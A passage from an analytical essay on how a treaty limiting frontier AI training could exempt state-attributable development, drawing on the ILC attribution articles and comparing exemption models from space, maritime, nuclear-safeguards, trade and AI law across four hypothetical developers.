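Under the attribution clause, the state asking for attribution would also have the best evidence of its own role. This partly solves the problem of access to evidence, since a ministry that ordered a training run can produce the order.

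But it also makes the ministry's evidence less trustworthy. The Court gives particular attention to statements that are unfavourable to the state whose representative makes them. If a minister says "we controlled this company" to escape responsibility for something worse, or to obtain an exemption, the statement serves the state's interests. If the same ministry had told a trading partner a year earlier that the company made all its own decisions, the earlier statement would be better evidence. The Court is also cautious about material prepared for a case and prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. An email approving the training data in March should count for more than a certificate that a ministry signs in October, after a rival has complained.

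The best evidence may be classified. Suppose a navy hires a developer to build a model that finds submarines. The contract would prove that the navy instructed the developer, but it might also reveal which submarines the navy can already find. The government could black out the model's purpose and leave the date, the signatures and the required model size visible, or it could let a few vetted inspectors read the whole contract. If it refused both, either it would have to go without the exemption or the other parties would have to accept a claim they cannot check.

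### Three ways to allocate the burden

The attribution clause provides that the treaty "does not apply" to certain development, and this wording leaves room for a dispute over who bears the burden of proof. A government accused of a breach could argue that its accuser must prove the whole case, including that the treaty applies. The accuser could answer that the government is asserting control and must prove it. Both arguments have support in the Court's 2007 statement of the rule. The Articles would not resolve the dispute, because the International Law Commission left the interpretation of treaties to the law of treaties.

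Suppose the only evidence of state control is a ministry's letter with everything except the date blacked out. If the state claiming control has to prove it, the letter is not enough and the treaty covers the run. A government that keeps its evidence secret therefore risks losing the exemption. The objection to this rule is that the most secret military projects, which governments would most want to exempt, would be the hardest to exempt.

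If the challenger has to disprove control, the same letter could be enough. The challenger would need evidence from inside another country to show that officials there did not give an order. It could rely on inference, as Britain did, but only if the surrounding facts were as revealing as Albania's behaviour. The Court has readily accepted pleas of military secrecy, so this rule would come close to letting each government decide its own exemptions.

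A compromise is to let a government's declaration stand until another party challenges it. Most declarations might then never need a hearing. But this would not help if the main AI powers accepted each other's claims, and training could finish while a challenge was under way. If the challenger had to disprove control, the compromise would also be no better than the rule that favours secrecy.

The exemption would probably be most workable if a state had to declare its control before training starts, and prove it as soon as anyone raises a reasoned doubt. Inspectors should also check some unchallenged declarations at random, and a challenged training run should not exceed the treaty's size limit until the state has proved control.

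Challengers need such a procedure because acting alone is risky. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, accepts that a state considering a response to a cyberattack may judge attribution as a reasonable state would. But CCDCOE explains that a state that takes countermeasures (normally unlawful measures in response to another state's breach) against the wrong state commits a wrong itself, even if its judgement was reasonable. Likewise, a party that wrongly disbelieved a declaration and retaliated could itself be in breach.

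### Records an inspector could check

Most of the relevant evidence is ordinary paperwork, and an inspector could read much of it without access to the model.

| Test | Most useful records | What an inspector could check without seeing the model |
|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | Founding statute or decree | Formal status, usually from public documents |
| Complete dependence (Article 4) | Appointments, budgets, staff transfers, minutes of disagreements with officials | Most of it, given access to the files of the developer and the ministry |
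| Governmental authority (Article 5) | The law that confers the power, and any contract that passes it on | Whether the power exists, but not always whether the model serves it |
| Instructions (Article 8) | A written order or contract that requires the training | Who gave the order, when, and what size of model it required |
| Effective control (Article 8) | Records of who chose the data and design and who approved changes during training | Who made each decision, but not whether the records belong to this model |

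Budgets are the easiest of these records to obtain but probably the least informative, because Nicaragua and Congo both proved outside support without proving control.

Approval records are much more useful, although an inspector would have to connect them with the right model. The developer could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered but does not disclose its contents. An inspector could later confirm that the model covered by the ministry's claim matches the one in the records. Data-centre logs could show how much computing the training run used, though it is harder to separate one run from another where state and commercial users share a facility. Neither method would show whether an official who signed an approval made a real choice or just agreed to what the company wanted.

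Inspectors would need to interview the engineers for that. The Court gives special attention to testimony that experienced judges have tested by cross-examination. In the Myanmar case, according to IIMM, the Court gave considerable weight to the UN body's witness statements and analytical reports because of the body's demanding methods. Treaty inspectors could produce evidence of similar quality if they interviewed staff separately, kept full notes and compared the answers with dated records.

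### A change of control during training

A company may begin a training run for its own reasons and come under state direction before the run ends, perhaps because a government uses emergency powers. Suppose the treaty's limit is 100 units of computing. The company uses 80 on its own initiative between January and April. A ministry then takes over, and its scientists direct the work until the total reaches 200.

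Because Article 8 attributes particular conduct, the first 80 units are the company's and the other 120 are the state's. On a literal reading of the attribution clause, the treaty covers only the 80 units, which are within the limit, so nobody has broken it even though the finished model is twice the permitted size. A company could plan for this by training almost to the limit and then inviting the ministry to take control.

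If the ministry became involved when the total was already 120, the run would have passed the limit while the treaty still applied. The ministry's later direction would not change that unless the clause included Article 11 and the government adopted the earlier training as its own.

The parties would also need to agree on when state direction began. The date on an order is clear but easy to falsify. The day officials actually took charge fits Article 8 best, but they may have done so gradually. Evidence from June would not prove control in January, just as Bemba's account of the spring of 1999 did not prove what Uganda had done the previous September. The date the government notified the other parties is the only one that everyone can verify. A sensible rule would start the exemption on the date of notification or of actual control, whichever was later.

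That still leaves 80 units of private training in the model. The strictest solution would count all the computing that went into a model and exempt a run only if state direction began before training did. Companies could no longer hand over a run just below the limit, but a government that took over a laboratory during a war would have to restart the training or accept the treaty's limits. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

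Drafters could instead divide the run at the point of transfer. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so the company could save one when the ministry took over and deposit its fingerprint with the inspectors. The company's copy would remain under the treaty with 80 units already counted against it. The ministry could continue training its own copy under the exemption but could not return the resulting model to the company for commercial use. The company would then gain little by inviting the ministry in, because it could sell only the version it had already trained.

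## How have other treaties separated state activity from private activity?

States can write their own treaty rules for separating public from private conduct instead of using the ILC Articles. Under Article 55, the Articles do not apply where "special rules of international law" govern the same question. Lawyers call this principle *lex specialis*, after a Latin maxim that a specific law displaces a general one. An AI treaty could exempt every company with a government shareholder, or no company at all, and a tribunal would have to apply the treaty's own definition.

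The Commission expected some treaties to define "the State" in their own way for a particular obligation, and its commentary cites the UN Convention against Torture as an example. The Convention covers torture only if a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in it. The Commission thought this definition was probably narrower than its own rules. That is debatable, since an official can acquiesce in a private gang's violence without instructing or controlling the gang. The commentary also mentions clauses that leave some regions of a federal state outside a treaty. Drafters who did not want provincial laboratories to benefit from an AI exemption could similarly limit it to national bodies.

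A special rule displaces the general rule only where the two are inconsistent or the parties meant one to exclude the other. Suppose an AI treaty treats a company as part of the state if the government owns more than half of it, and such a company hacks a foreign hospital. The ownership rule probably doesn't determine who is responsible for the attack, because the parties wrote it to set the scope of limits on training. The hospital's government might still argue that it does. The treaty could prevent this dispute with one sentence limiting the ownership rule to the exemption.

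It can also be hard to tell whether a clause is a special attribution rule. NAFTA, the former trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, required each party to ensure that its state enterprises respected its investment obligations when they used governmental authority it had delegated to them. The tribunal in *Mesa Power v. Canada* treated this clause as a special attribution rule, so the acts of three Canadian enterprises were attributable to Canada only if the enterprises had used such authority. Viñuales, in *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, finds this reading plausible but thinks the clause could equally be a primary rule requiring each state to supervise its enterprises. On that reading, the general attribution rules would have applied in full, and more of the enterprises' conduct might have been attributable to Canada.

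NAFTA did not define "governmental authority", so the tribunal had to use Article 5 of the ILC Articles to interpret the term. If drafters write their own test for AI but leave its main terms undefined, tribunals may apply the ILC's rules anyway.

### Making states responsible for private activity

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 departs furthest from the general rule on private conduct. Under Article VI, reproduced in the UN space office's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted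 to allow companies as well.

Lawyers can read Article VI in two ways. On the stronger reading, whatever a private satellite operator does in space counts as its state's conduct. On the weaker one, the state only has to make sure that the operator follows the treaty. If a government supervises a company carefully and the company breaks the rules anyway, the government is responsible only on the stronger reading. The text gives that reading some support, because it makes states responsible for national activities and, separately, for "assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. The first responsibility would add little if it meant only supervision. But a duty to supervise seems less necessary if every private breach is already the state's own.

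Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities" or explain which state is the "appropriate" one. An AI treaty that copied this wording would leave it unclear which state is responsible for, and which must supervise, a developer that is incorporated in Delaware, rents a data centre in Abu Dhabi and employs engineers in London.

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes four kinds of state liable for damage to other parties: the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, the state whose territory is used, and the state whose facility is used. The later Liability Convention makes this liability absolute for damage on the ground. If a private rocket falls on a foreign farm, the farmer's government does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that officials controlled the company.

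The AI equivalent would make each party responsible for all frontier development by its national developers, so a government would gain nothing by moving a project between a ministry and a company. But drafters should be careful when combining this rule with the attribution clause. If one article made the state responsible for all national AI development and another exempted development attributable to a state, a company could argue that every training run was exempt. The reference to the ILC Articles would be a good answer, since the exemption would use the general attribution rules rather than this special one, but it would be safer to state this explicitly in the treaty.

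Governments would also be accepting responsibility for much more private activity than they did under the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when they carried out nearly all space activity themselves. Private companies already do most frontier AI development, and a training run is harder to detect than a rocket launch.

### Exempting ships by their current work

The law of the sea comes closer to a state-owner exemption. Under Article 236 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), the rules on protecting the marine environment do not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships that a state owns or operates and uses, "for the time being, only on government non-commercial service". Article 3 of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has almost the same wording.

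The exemption for these other ships depends on both who owns or operates the ship and what work it is doing. A navy-owned tanker is exempt while it refuels frigates. If the navy uses it the following month to carry crude oil for sale, the pollution rules apply to that voyage. A private tanker that delivers fuel to the navy is normally not exempt, because the state neither owns nor operates it. If the navy charters the ship without a crew and puts its own officers in charge, the state operates it, even though a company still owns it.

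The state must still take measures to ensure that an exempt ship acts consistently with the rules "so far as is reasonable and practicable", as long as the measures don't impair the ship's operations. This duty is weak, since the navy is likely to judge what impairs its own operations, but it stops a government from treating the exemption as permission to ignore pollution altogether.

Article 32 preserves the immunity of government ships on non-commercial service, so a coastal state cannot arrest a foreign warship that breaks its rules. In return, Article 31 makes the flag state internationally responsible if the ship causes damage by breaking the coastal state's rules on passage or other rules of international law. The coastal state does not have to show who on board gave the order.

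But the protection is narrower than the exemption. Article 31 is one of the convention's rules on the territorial sea, the strip of water nearest the coast, while Article 236 applies everywhere. If a warship discharges oil on the high seas, Article 236 exempts it from the convention's environmental rules and Article 31 gives nobody a claim, so an injured country would have to rely on general international law. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by making the state's liability at least as wide as its exemption.

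A similar clause would exempt a developer that the state owns or operates only while it was working for the government and not for customers. The treaty would then cover subscriptions to a ministry's chatbot, which the attribution clause would not achieve. But an AI model outlasts the work that produced it. When a tanker returns to commercial service, the pollution rules apply to its next voyage, and nobody needs to revisit the last one. When a ministry sells a model, the oversized training run is already over. The clause would therefore have to bring the model under the treaty at the moment of sale and count the computing used to train it.

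### Withdrawing nuclear material from inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid those countries from using nuclear reactors in submarines, so a government may want to remove uranium from inspection for a permitted military purpose. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets out how to do this.

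The government first informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that the activity does not break an earlier promise to use the material peacefully, and that nobody will make the material into a weapon while inspections are suspended. The government and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will be suspended. The government keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

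The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the agency about arrangements for submarine fuel.

This procedure does not depend on ownership and would work the same way whether a navy yard or a private contractor handled the fuel. An AI treaty could treat computing similarly. A government might notify a treaty body that 10,000 chips in a named data centre would do exempt work from January to June. Inspectors would know how much computing was exempt and until when, without learning what the model was for. A navy that does not want to reveal which submarines it can find would find this easier to accept than handing over its contract with the developer.

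Inspectors can weigh uranium when it leaves inspection and again when it returns, and a gram in a submarine reactor cannot also be in a power station. Checking AI chips the same way would not account for a model trained on them while they were withdrawn, because anyone with access could copy the model and use it elsewhere. The model would stay outside inspection even after the chips returned. An AI version would need a second arrangement for the model itself, including a ban on commercial use.

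Paragraph 14 also sets no limit on how much material a state can withdraw. This is less troubling for naval fuel than for computing, because a country can run only so many submarines, but a government could withdraw as much computing as its largest training run required. Drafters of an AI treaty would probably want a ceiling.

### Drawing the line by ownership

Trade agreements often use a simple numerical test. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which links countries around the Pacific with the United Kingdom, defines a state-owned enterprise as one that engages mainly in commercial activities and meets any of these conditions:

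- a government directly owns more than 50% of the share capital;
- it controls more than 50% of the voting rights through ownership interests;
- it has the power to appoint a majority of the board.

An official could apply these tests quickly using a company's registration documents, which makes them much easier to apply than effective control. They also give clear answers about some of the Chinese and Gulf developers. On the public facts, DeepSeek would not qualify, because state investors own a little under 5% of it. Humain probably would, because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns it. The Saudi government might not meet the first condition, which includes the word "directly", because it owns Humain through the fund, but it could still meet one of the other two.

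The CPTPP uses the definition to impose extra duties. State-owned enterprises must generally buy and sell on commercial terms, and the treaty limits the help governments can give them. A government that dislikes those duties has a reason to keep its stake below the threshold. If the same threshold granted an exemption instead, a government would have a reason to buy a larger stake.

Buying a majority of a leading developer would be expensive. At DeepSeek's reported valuation, the Chinese state would have to spend roughly 280 billion yuan (more than $40 billion) to raise its holding to just over half. But a government could gain the power to appoint most of the board for almost nothing, through a golden share or a change in the law. If drafters used the CPTPP definition for an exemption, they should leave out the third condition, on board appointments, or require real ownership as well.

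In the agreement that replaced NAFTA, the United States, Mexico and Canada widened the definition to include companies that a government has the power to control through a minority stake. That makes sense when the aim is to stop governments from hiding state companies behind private shareholders. But using the wider definition in an exemption would bring back the argument about control that a numerical test is meant to avoid.

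The CPTPP also contains something like a declared list. Its annexes contain exceptions for particular companies, including Malaysia's exception for Petronas, its national oil company. The parties negotiated these exceptions, so other governments could object to an entry before they signed.

A company's classification under one set of rules does not automatically carry over to another. Viñuales discusses *InterTrade v. Czech Republic*, in which an investor complained about a tender run by a Czech public body. The European Commission had classified the body as a "public contracting entity" under EU law, and the investor argued that this supported attributing the body's conduct to the state. The tribunal applied the general attribution rules instead, and a majority found that the conduct was not attributable. So a developer that counts as state-owned under a trade agreement would not be exempt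 from an AI treaty for that reason alone.

### Public work and national security in AI law

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the size of models, and it contains no exemption based on state ownership of a developer.

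Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence sets stricter obligations for public activity than for private activity. Parties must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors "acting on their behalf". They must also address the risks from other private actors, but may do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare which approach it will take.

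The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives "on their behalf" a broad meaning. The phrase covers work that a private actor does because a public authority has delegated its responsibilities to that actor or directed it to act. Examples include public procurement and private actors "operating pursuant to a contract with a public authority". The term "public authority" also includes private people who exercise official powers.

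Delegation and direction resemble Articles 5 and 8 of the ILC Articles, but the reference to contracts appears to go further. For example, a company that supplies a tax ministry with a model for flagging suspicious returns has no governmental authority under Article 5, but under the convention it would probably be acting on the ministry's behalf. This is uncertain because "procurement" might refer only to the ministry's own decision to buy, and the explanatory report is a guide to the text, not an authoritative interpretation.

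A government contract therefore brings a company's work under the convention's firmer obligations, whereas it might have the opposite effect under the attribution clause. Under the convention, a government has no reason to exaggerate its role, and a company that wanted to avoid the firmer obligations would try to show that it was working on its own account.

The exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention depend on the subject of the work. The Council explains that a party need not apply the convention to work that protects national security, whoever does it, so a private contractor is treated the same as an intelligence agency. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It does not cover national defence at all, because the Council's founding statute excludes defence from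 the organisation's work.

The convention also exempts research and development until someone makes the system available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. After release, systems should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". This approach would suit the government chatbot that later goes on sale, because its release would bring its earlier development under the rules. It would be much less useful in a treaty that limits training, because a dangerous model might do harm before its release.

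Most governments have yet to ratify the convention. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China (Council of Europe, 2026). Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, as it stood in late October, listed one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May, and no date of entry into force. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications would be needed, including at least three from member states.

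In their declarations so far, parties have taken different approaches to private developers. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, a 2024 law that binds companies across its member states.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act also exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", again regardless of who is involved. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption much narrower than the convention's, which covers activities related to protecting national security interests. A government could argue that almost any frontier model relates to national security, but it could hardly argue that a model also used for everyday writing is exclusively military.

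The preamble to the Act deals with systems that change use. If an army lends a military planning system to a disaster relief agency, even temporarily, the Act covers the system's use in relief work. The Act covers a system from the start if a company sells it for both military and civilian purposes. If a defence ministry buys a civilian system and uses it only for defence, that use is exempt, but the company's sales to everyone else are not.

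Article 2(3) refers to AI *systems*, meaning finished products, whereas the Act has separate duties for the general-purpose *models* on which companies build them. A company that adapted a model solely for a defence ministry could claim the exemption for the resulting product, but it would have a much weaker claim for the original model, which by definition can do many different tasks. An AI treaty that limited training would have to apply the purpose test at the training stage, when the developer may not yet know all the model's uses.

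### Five clauses and four developers

These models suggest several ways to write an exemption. Suppose negotiators are choosing between five:

- **Attribution** exempts AI development that is attributable to a party under Articles 4, 5 and 8 of the ILC Articles.
- **Ownership threshold** exempts any developer that meets the CPTPP definition of a state-owned enterprise.
- **Declared list** exempts any developer that a party names in an annex, and other parties have no veto.
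- **Purpose of use** exempts training for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever does it.
- **Attribution plus accepted liability** is the first clause with a condition: the government must promise in advance to compensate other countries for harm the model causes.

Four developers each plan a training run above the treaty's size limit. Civil servants in a defence ministry's laboratory will train a general-purpose model for the army and the tax office. A private lab has a classified navy contract for a system that finds submarines. The contract lets the lab decide how to build the system, and the lab chooses to train a new model with no other use. A commercial company, 60% state-owned, will train a chatbot for banks because its managers expect to make money. The fourth developer has no state shareholders, but a ministry has ordered it under an emergency law to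 train an epidemic-forecasting model of a specified size.

| Developer | Attribution | Ownership threshold | Declared list | Purpose of use | Attribution plus accepted liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry laboratory | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if named | Not exempt | Exempt if the state accepts liability |
| Private lab with a classified contract | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if named | Exempt | Not exempt |
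| Majority state-owned company | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt if named | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Private company under a binding order | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if named | Not exempt | Exempt if the state accepts liability |

The ministry laboratory is the most obviously public of the four developers, yet the ownership threshold does not exempt it, because it has no shares and is not mainly a commercial enterprise. Trade negotiators could leave such bodies out of the definition because other parts of a trade agreement already bind the government itself. Anyone who copied the definition into an AI exemption would have to add government bodies by name. The purpose clause does not exempt the laboratory either, because the tax office will share the model. If the laboratory trained a separate model for the army alone, that training run would be exempt.

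The attribution and purpose clauses give different results for the private lab. The attribution clause depends on who decided to train the model. The navy wanted a system but did not order the company to train a new model, so the training is the company's own conduct and is not exempt. The purpose clause depends on what the model is for, and it exempts the run because the model has only a military use. If the contract had specified a new model above the size limit, the attribution clause would probably exempt the run too.

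The purpose clause fits better if negotiators want to protect military work, since armies buy so much of it from companies. It also avoids disputes about who controlled the engineers. But the model's purpose is classified too, so other governments would have to trust the navy's description of it or agree on a procedure like the IAEA's, which limits how much secret work they have to accept without seeing it.

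Unless its government lists it, the majority state-owned company is exempt only under the ownership threshold, because its chatbot serves no security purpose and its managers made the decision themselves. That result is correct if a state-owner exemption should follow ownership, but a private competitor that trained the same chatbot for the same banks would have to obey the limit.

The result is reversed for the company under a binding order. The emergency order makes the training attributable to the state under Article 8, but it doesn't change who owns the company, so the state-owner exemption doesn't apply. The purpose clause doesn't exempt the training either, because an epidemic forecast is not exclusively a matter of national security, although a government in the middle of an epidemic might well claim that it is. If the order had been for a missile-guidance model, the purpose clause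 would exempt the training.

A declared list could exempt all four developers or none, depending only on what each government writes down. Inspectors could quickly check whether a developer is exempt, but the list could also reveal that a particular private lab does secret work. If amendments need months of notice, the epidemic may be over before the company under the emergency order is exempt. But if they take effect overnight, a government could add any company whose training run was about to break the limit.

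An exemption modelled on the law of the sea would divide the developers differently again. The ministry laboratory would be exempt because the state operates it and the users of its work, the army and the tax office, are part of the government. The chatbot company would lose its exemption because its work is commercial, and the private lab would not qualify because the state neither owns nor operates it. The company under the emergency order would qualify only if officials took over running the work, which an order to train a model does not require.

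Adding accepted liability to the attribution clause does not change which runs are eligible, but it might change which ones governments claim. The ministry could keep its laboratory's model on its own computers, so the government might be willing to accept liability for it. The risk is greater with the company under the emergency order because the company may want to sell the forecasting model after the epidemic. The government would then owe compensation for harm to foreign customers it had never dealt with. It could protect itself by forbidding the sale in the original order or by requiring the company to reimburse any compensation it paid.
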